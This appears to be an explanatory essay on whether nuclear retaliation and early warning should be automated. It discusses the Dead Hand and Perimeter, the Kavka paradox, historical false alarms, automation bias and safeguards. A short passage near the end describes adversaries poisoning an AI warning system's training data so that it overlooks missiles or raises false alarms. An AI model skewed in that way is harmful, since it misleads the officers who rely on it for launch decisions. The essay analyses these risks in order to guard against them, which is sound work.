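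The Court's reasoning makes it hard to defend the threat of nuclear use while condemning every possible use. The Court said that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it in that case is illegal too, and even the states that defended deterrence did not argue otherwise. A defender of deterrence who accepts this must hold that a launch could be right in at least some extreme case. Someone would then have to judge, probably in minutes, whether that case had arrived.

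## What is the case for automating retaliation?

When defenders of deterrence say that a nuclear launch could be right, they usually have retaliation in mind. A few strategists have argued that a machine should carry out this one kind of launch, because a leader may be unable or unwilling to order it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy expects its victim to retaliate.
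2. An enemy might kill the victim's leaders, or cut their links to their forces, before they could give an order. Strategists call this a decapitation strike.
3. Leaders who survived might see no reason to retaliate, since killing millions of foreigners would not bring back their own dead.
4. An enemy who counted on either outcome might risk an attack.
5. A machine could outlive the leaders and would have no second thoughts, so an enemy who knew about it would not attack.

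People who argue for automating retaliation want to prevent nuclear war. They think an enemy might be tempted to attack if it believed it could prevent retaliation by breaking the human chain of command. If they are right, an automated system will deter that attack and never have to fire.

### Commitment and the Doomsday Machine

Schelling pointed out in 1960 that someone who wants to deter an opponent can gain by having fewer options. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) gives the example of a small country that will resist any invasion, even if resistance is suicidal. A larger neighbour that knows this may leave it alone. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and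 can still steer.

The strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version of the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device buried deep underground, which he called the Doomsday Machine, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the United States. The device would frighten any enemy who understood it, and nobody could stop it from retaliating. Kahn nevertheless rejected it because, if it failed to deter an attack, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene.

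A machine that only fired a country's existing missiles would do less damage than Kahn's doomsday machine but have the same weakness. The country makes its threat believable by giving up the power to stop the machine, and it would need that power if the warning of an attack turned out to be false.

### Kavka's paradox

Kavka asked whether it could be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation can't rely on bluffing, because the enemy would probably learn of the bluff through leaks or spies. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and save nobody.

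Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do what you know is wrong. A man who plans to shoot his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is already doing something wrong, even if the insult never comes. Kavka countered that when an enormous number of lives is at stake, people should do what has the best expected results, provided the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The nation's intention to retaliate meets this condition because it will very likely prevent the attack, and so the retaliation too. On this view, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

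A good leader would also find it very hard to form that intention, because rational people can't sincerely intend to do something they believe they will have conclusive reasons not to do. Kavka concluded that such a leader might have a duty to become a worse person, for example through re-education that left them wanting revenge. He mentioned two alternatives from the strategic literature. A leader could hand control of the weapons to people who already want revenge, or to machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

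Philosophers disagreed about the paradox. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention to retaliate is wrong, and David Gauthier argued that carrying it out can be rational if forming it was. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka and saw no contradiction in approving of the intention while condemning the retaliation, since they are different acts at different times. Jeff McMahan thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but in *Deterrence and Deontology* he denies that the argument from wrongful intentions is one of them.

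Building the machine avoids only part of the paradox. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without forming the troubling intention. The leader doesn't have to want revenge, and nobody has to make a wrongful choice after the attack. But the leader still chooses to switch the machine on, knowing that it will kill millions of innocent people if the enemy attacks. Kavka compares taking a risk of killing with speeding to hospital with an ill passenger, but that driver hopes to hit nobody, and a death would not be part of the plan. A closer comparison is a householder who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens the door. Being asleep when it went off wouldn't excuse him, and automatic nuclear retaliation would mostly kill people who had no part in the attack.

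Automating retaliation therefore seems to move the wrong to the moment someone switches the machine on. Someone who judges acts by their expected results may accept that, because switching it on could save more lives than it risks. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill the innocent still objects, but now to what the person who switched it on did. If the leader kept a secret off switch, the paradox would return, because a good leader would have every reason to use it after an attack.

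Lewis also doubted that real deterrence was ever paradoxical. After a large attack, he argued, a president would not know how much of the country was left. Surrender might be best, or a strike on the enemy's remaining missiles might save the survivors. A president who intended to retaliate only if it might do some good would therefore still be a terrifying opponent. If Lewis is right, an enemy can't safely count on the victim's leaders to do nothing, so automating retaliation would add little deterrence, and it would remove the leaders' chance to surrender.

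### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, informally known as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. By his account it worked in four steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow region. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allowed the station to act without further orders.
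2. Devices at the station checked whether it had lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons had exploded nearby.
3. If both had happened, the equipment composed a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launched themselves and flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order. The nuclear missiles then fired without any action by their local crews.

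On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the last two steps with real missiles. A rocket from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, but they seemed unremarkable at the time.

People clearly had to activate the system, but their role after that is less clear. Blair says that a small team at the station carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), three officers deep in a bunker were to launch the command rockets. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the system as transferring launch authority to an officer in the bunker. An officer with that authority may decide not to use it. A technician following a procedure is not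 supposed to decide anything, but could still have stopped the launch by refusing to carry out the procedure, if it was necessary. Nobody outside the system seems to know whether its designers wanted the technician to be able to do this or merely failed to prevent it.

Accounts of Perimeter's history also differ. A West Hawaii Today article (2012) on Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, calls it "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. Blair reported that it was still running in 1993 and that the Russians were spending lavishly to modernise it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who says it has been improved and still works.

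The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes it an odd example of deterrence, since a threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Perimeter may have had more effect on Soviet leaders than on American ones. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether any missiles land instead of launching at the first alarm. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, because it suggests that some automation could prevent mistaken launches.

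### The call for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, want a faster system than Perimeter. They argue that new weapons leave the president less time to decide. Bombers in the 1950s took hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy cruise missile might arrive with no warning. They therefore suggest that the president choose responses in advance, and that AI detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

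*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, explained the design. After each election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response chosen for the most similar one. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

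In automatic mode, the software would still judge whether an attack was real and which scenario it most resembled, although Lowther and McGiffin say that this design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. An attack that nobody had imagined would get the response planned for a different one. The system would also act while the missiles were still in flight. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so a faulty radar could not have set it off. If the algorithms disagreed, someone would have to decide in the few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short.

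Critics objected at once. *Strangelove redux* reports that Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College warned of an accidental launch. The idea has little support even among conservatives who want more AI in nuclear planning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation proposes using AI to estimate how China would react to different American strikes, but rules out letting a computer decide on nuclear use.

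The most important reply is that the United States doesn't need to retaliate within six minutes. It keeps missile submarines hidden at sea, which would survive an attack that destroyed every silo and bomber base. This ability to retaliate after a first attack is called a second-strike capability. Even if a hypersonic missile hit before the president could order a response, the submarines could still retaliate hours or days later. Lowther and McGiffin themselves list a stronger second strike as an alternative to automation. They object that it would mean accepting many American deaths before responding, but once the missiles were on their way, a faster response would not save those people, except perhaps by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

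Submarines protect the weapons but not the person who gives the order. Governments have addressed this without automating the decision, by giving officers instructions or authority in advance, which is called pre-delegation. Each British prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Bruce Blair says that American commanders had authority, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. An officer with the power to launch might misuse it. A machine would have no ambitions that could lead it to do so, but it also couldn't notice that its instructions no longer made sense.

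North Korea has fewer ways to protect its forces and more reason to fear for its leader. American troops seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in February. North Korea then revised its constitution, and Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* links the change to both events. Despite its headline, the article says that the head of the nuclear command, whom Kim Jong Un appoints, may decide on retaliation under delegated authority. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) adds that the law has probably allowed such delegation for years, given the country's 2022 nuclear law. North Korea therefore seems to have chosen a person to act if its leader can't, despite its strong fear of decapitation.

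People under pressure may still prefer automated retaliation. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider runs crisis games in which players fear losing control of their nuclear forces. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, some players gave launch authority to officers at missile sites, but in many games players wanted to automate the launch completely. They rarely explained how they would do it, so the games are better evidence that automation is tempting than that it would work.

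The reply about submarines could also weaken. ChinaTalk lists among its topics the possibility that AI will make the oceans transparent, letting an enemy find submarines. It also summarises its guests as thinking that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. One plausible reason is that Russia relies more on land-based missiles. But if an enemy could find and sink every submarine, automation would be at its most useful and its most dangerous, because a dead hand would have fewer weapons left and would have to fire them on warning, before they were destroyed too.

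### Automation as a tool of coercion

A threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack is already fairly believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller is much less believable, because the leader would have to choose to carry it out knowing that retaliation was nearly certain. A leader who wanted to seize territory might therefore gain more from automation than one who only wanted to survive.

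Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this on British citizens and members of parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version also confirmed that the system was on.

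The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first study, a sentence told participants whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed it from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the difference between the two versions. Members of the public each read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

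| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO fought | Support for NATO fighting | Expected chance of a mistaken launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 points | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | Down, but not statistically significant | Up |
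| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change, about 39% in both versions | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

The public results fit the theory that people find automated threats more believable, although the effect on support for fighting was less robust. The MPs' results are harder to explain, because they thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions but were less willing to fight when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have found it easier to justify to voters why they backed down. The experiment did not test either explanation. Because each MP read both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

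Even in the automated version of the first study, around 42% of the public still supported fighting, so the threat left many people undeterred. The participants were not at real risk of losing a city, and few MPs are nuclear experts. The study is also weak evidence about the original case for a dead hand, because it tested a threat meant to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already more believable, so automation can add less credibility to it.

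Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building these systems but warn that an aggressor might build one to keep other countries from helping its victim. Better protection for a nuclear force can encourage aggression even without automation. In *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*, the Institute for the Study of War argues that hardening North Korea's nuclear command could embolden the regime to provoke its neighbours.

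A leader might also bluff by announcing an automated system and never switching it on. In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed the claim, which ruled out a bluff. In a real crisis, the other side would have no visible proof of the commitment, because a computer that is ready to launch looks much like one that isn't. Schwartz and Horowitz think the threat could work even if the target only suspected it was true. They suggest that a leader could make it more believable with a test, a public announcement or a private message, or could stay deliberately vague.

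If bluffing became common, governments would learn to ignore such announcements, and a leader who wanted to be believed would have a reason to switch the system on. An opponent who mistook the threat for a bluff could then set off a nuclear war that neither leader had chosen.

### How much accident risk is deterrence worth?

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a country has a 0.2% chance each year of suffering a deliberate nuclear attack, and an automated system would halve this to 0.1%. The system could also launch by mistake. If the yearly chance of that exceeds 0.1%, the system adds more risk than it removes, making nuclear war more likely.

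If the chance of a mistaken launch were 0.02% a year, the total would fall to 0.12%. Over fifty years, the risk of at least one such disaster would drop from about 9.5% to 5.8%. If the chance were 0.3%, the total would rise to 0.4% a year, or about 18% over fifty years.

The calculation treats a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack as equally bad. It also assumes that the yearly risks stay constant and are small enough to add together, that people would launch by mistake equally often with or without the system, and that the rival doesn't respond by automating its own forces.

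Changing these assumptions can strengthen or weaken the case. If a system like Perimeter cut the chance of a mistaken human launch by 0.05 percentage points a year by letting leaders wait out false alarms, the country could tolerate a 0.15% chance of a mistaken launch by the machine. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act before any missile landed, so its automatic mode would not offer that benefit. If the rival built a similar system that prevented no further attacks, and each system had a 0.06% chance of a mistaken launch, the total risk would be 0.22%, so the two systems together would increase the risk even though either alone would have reduced it.

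The case depends most on how much deterrence automation is assumed to add. A country with submarines at sea already deters most attacks that a machine could deter. If automation cut the country's annual risk of attack only from 0.2% to 0.19%, it would do more harm than good once mistaken launches averaged more than one in ten thousand years.

Leaders would probably switch the system on only in a crisis. If they did so once a decade, the original limit of 0.1% a year would allow a 1% chance of a mistaken launch in each crisis. That limit may be no easier to meet, because sensors and communications would be under the most strain in a crisis. Blair considered Perimeter's accident risk impossible to know but was sure that it rose in a crisis.

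Engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch to be 95% confident, from the operating record alone, that an automated retaliation system would launch by mistake less than once in a thousand years.

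## Does a human in the loop prevent a mistaken launch?

No country has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. Warning systems have produced many false alarms, and in every serious case on the public record, people realised in time that no attack was under way. They usually realised this by checking something other than the faulty output, such as a second sensor or raw satellite images. A leader whose only information came from an AI system could not make that check.

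### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

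The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had somehow reached the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, some people doubted the warning from the start because tensions with Moscow were low. The organization says it took six minutes to establish that the satellites didn't confirm an attack, while the National Security Archive says eight. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute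 away from phoning Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story second-hand, and it may be about a different alarm.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports two senators' investigation of the next serious failure. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff phoned NORAD, which saw no launches. Bomber crews still started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

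Within minutes, staff at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from one command post to another.

The fault was in the communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff couldn't see the error. Three days later, engineers recreated the conditions to find the fault, which set off the same alarm again.

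Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. They also noticed an air of confusion after the officers had rejected the warning, and wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that followed false data. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, however, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An order to start a bomber's engines falls far short of an order to launch, but Soviet officers might have noticed it and raised their own alert. Asked about this by journalists, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

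Duty officers routinely rejected false warnings, and most alarms never reached senior commanders. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days. Hart and Goldwater list only four alarms that went up to senior commanders. One began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and another when the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts five because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980, although the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says that alarm stayed below the senior commanders' level. No alarm led to the final type of conference, which would have included the president.

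### Petrov's satellites and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this should have made it harder to mistake natural phenomena for missiles. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But they also looked at the pictures the satellites were sending and couldn't see any missiles.

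Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. The system had officially entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were common. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He reported that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, ground radars showed nothing unusual some minutes later, when they would have picked up real missiles. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

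Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The computer's alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly and would probably have recognised this one as false without Petrov. Even if the leaders had believed it, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which only makes it physically possible to send a launch order. Under Soviet procedure they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. Podvig's reconstruction relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents are available, so details such as the exact timing remain uncertain.

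Accounts of the 1995 alarm differ even more. On 25 January, a Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, says the rocket looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine and that Russia prepared to launch a nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin a day later.

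Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar operators probably never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than earlier ones from the same site. *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005) reports that the Russian military insisted its system had stopped the alarm at the right point. The military never disclosed the details, so the case is weaker evidence for human judgement than the American alarms, where investigators could establish what staff at each command post saw.

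### When people make the mistake

In all these cases the human check worked. A failure might have left nobody to record it, so we can't tell from the record how often people would fail. The record does include smaller human errors. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran training data to demonstrate his system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A fictitious Chinese missile attack appeared at command centres all the way up to the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

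In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the order as a mistake. The remaining centre put its unit on alert.

People have also killed civilians after misjudging aircraft. A few weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and said they had taken it for a military plane, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

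Such mistakes fit a wider pattern. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and partner states. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or thinking something was true when it wasn't. In a warning centre, that would mean believing in attacks that weren't happening. However, the study didn't test anyone in a warning centre, and two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements.

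### What a human check is worth

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

P(attack | alarm) = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

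A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory explains that no single method can settle how likely nuclear war is, so nobody knows the true value of *p*, the daily chance of an attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose *p* is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. Then about 999 in 1,000 alarms would be false.

The table shows how often a false alarm would get through if people examined each alarm and rejected most of the false ones.

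| Share of false alarms that people accept | How often a false alarm gets through |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | About once every 274 years |
| 10% | About once every 27 years |
| 90% | About once every 3 years |

In the last row, people accept most false alarms because the system that raised the alarm also shapes nearly everything they see. All three rows have a human in the loop, but mistakes get through ninety times as often in the last row as in the first, so a human check is useful to the extent that it is independent of the machine.

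An alarm that people accept would not necessarily cause a launch, since a leader would still have to order one. But the leader should remain very sceptical, because even if people accept only 1% of false alarms and never reject a real one, an accepted alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real.

An alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis. If the daily chance of attack rises to one in 1,000, an alarm has about an even chance of being real before anyone checks it. Petrov and the American officers of 1979 were right to take the political situation into account. During a war, the same reasoning would have made them more inclined to believe a false alarm, perhaps with good reason.

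Making the sensors more sensitive doesn't necessarily help either. Hart and Goldwater described how the system's operators kept struggling to detect every launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant signals. Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, recommends receiver operating characteristic curves, which show how many false alarms a detector produces at each level of sensitivity, as one way to reduce errors. If the system in the example detected 99.9% of attacks but gave twice as many false alarms, an alarm would be half as likely to be real.

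### What makes people less independent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were ordinary people doing a simple task with nothing at risk, and the study predates the AI models that officials use now.

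*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, 2024) suggests that organisations can make the problem better or worse. It compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The study found that the Army had placed more trust in its system's automatic mode, while the Navy gave its crews a larger role. But that larger role did not stop the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, from shooting down the Iranian airliner.

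Shanahan and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expect stress to make automation bias worse in a nuclear crisis. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this on serving nuclear warning officers.

Checking independently also takes time. In 1979 someone had to contact the radar sites and wait for an answer. During another false alarm, about a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon, Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. If an AI system had already given him a confident answer, he would have been strongly tempted to spend those minutes on what to do next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*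 warns that AI could speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

Opaque outputs also remove clues. In June 1980 the officers noticed that the numbers kept changing and that different screens disagreed. A system that merged these readings into one line reading "attack, 97% confidence" would have hidden both problems. Lin adds that machine learning finds correlations and can't by itself explain what caused a signal, which is what a duty officer needs to know.

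Lin also argues that an AI system responsible for merging all the early-warning data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 alarm as real, because a realistic exercise reproduces the sensor data of a real attack. Only someone who looked beyond those data could have recognised the mistake. He is probably right about a system that received its data from NORAD's computers, but where an AI gets its data may matter as much as how capable it is. In 1979 the radars and satellites themselves showed no attack, so a system connected directly to them could have detected the contradiction.

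Scarce training data is harder to fix. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that history offers very few nuclear crises for AI to learn from. If asked about a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base, the model of China's reactions that Peters proposes might still give precise figures, such as a 68% chance of conventional attacks on American bases and a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam. Nobody could check whether 10% was right, but a commander might trust it more than an adviser who said "possible but unlikely".

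An enemy could also tamper with the system. Su and colleagues warn that someone could skew the output by corrupting the training data, and that the system's opacity would make this hard to notice. A state planning an attack might teach a system to overlook certain missiles, and a third party might try to create a false alarm. Shanahan adds that adversaries could fake audio or video of a leader's statements in a crisis. Such a fake could mislead both the machine and the person checking it.

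### The school in Minab

A conventional strike in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what went wrong when people and AI choose targets together. On 28 February, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, the strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Agahi says it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

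Whether AI was to blame for the strike on the school is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes of the school strike were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

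Amodei's point about the final decision and the officials' explanation could both be true. If the intelligence was out of date, a person who relied on it to approve the target was not an independent check. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Palantir could also be right. In 1999, before such systems existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on outdated maps and picked the wrong building. The strike on Minab is therefore better evidence that human approval can fail than that AI caused the failure.

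### How AI could prevent false alarms

AI could help by preventing some false alarms. Software that compared launch announcements with radar tracks might have identified the Norwegian rocket for the operators. In Petrov's case, a system trained on many satellite images in different lighting might have recognised the glare, although the satellites were so new that there may not have been enough images to train it. The chip failure didn't require AI. NORAD afterwards added an ordinary program to check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data.

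Warning officers also held 3,703 routine conferences in those eighteen months, almost seven a day, in addition to the 147 about possible threats. A filter like the one Northrop Grumman was developing could leave them more time for the difficult cases. Su and colleagues note that AI could also detect an attack sooner, giving leaders more time to respond, though this gain would disappear if planners then expected a faster decision.

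A more reliable system could also make people less careful. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators rejected false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. The number of false alarms that get through is the number the system produces multiplied by the share that people accept, so better software makes a mistaken launch less likely only if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than it raises that share. In the example above, if AI reduced false alarms from one every 1,000 days to one every 10,000, but people came to accept 10% of them instead of 1%, one would still get through about every 274 years.

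Engineers could limit this problem by using AI only to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, such as a faulty sensor, a known space launch or a disagreement between radars. Such a system could never make an attack look more certain. It might wrongly persuade officers to dismiss a real attack, but a country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate. The same mistake would do much more harm to a country that depended on vulnerable land-based missiles. Su and colleagues observe that the fear of missing a stealthy attack could push governments to adopt more AI more quickly.

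### Which safeguards would help?

Separate sensor channels have the best record of catching false alarms. Suppose two independent systems each give one false alarm every 1,000 days. Both would give one on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. If each also detected 99% of attacks, and the chance of an attack on any given day were one in a million, a double alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real, compared with 0.1% for a single one. These figures don't hold if data from both systems passes through the same faulty component. In June 1980 a faulty chip corrupted the messages from NORAD, and officers found the error because some of the sensors also sent data to them directly.

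An AI system that merged every source could become another shared component. Officers would need to keep access to the separate feeds, and could record their own judgement before seeing the system's output. Procedures matter as much as system design. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the people who decide whether an attack is happening separate from those who would respond to it.

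The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks for anything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Past investigations found faults. After the 1980 alarms, technicians audited more than 400 circuits in NORAD's system and corrected wiring errors. NORAD also built a separate $16 million test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. But these changes came after the alarms, and GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

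AI would be harder to review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that reviewers can still assume that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. An update could also change how a model behaves after it has passed a review. Secrecy is another obstacle because, as Podvig finds, it limits what nuclear organisations learn from their mistakes. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports on how the military uses AI in nuclear operations. These could at least show reviewers where to look.

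Kimball also suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions likely to lead to nuclear escalation. Lin describes a case where one might help. If an AI system had authority to attack satellites in a conventional war, it might destroy some that also served the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. A firebreak could stop the system until a person approved the attack. It would not help if a person believed a false assessment and acted on it, because the action would then have human approval.

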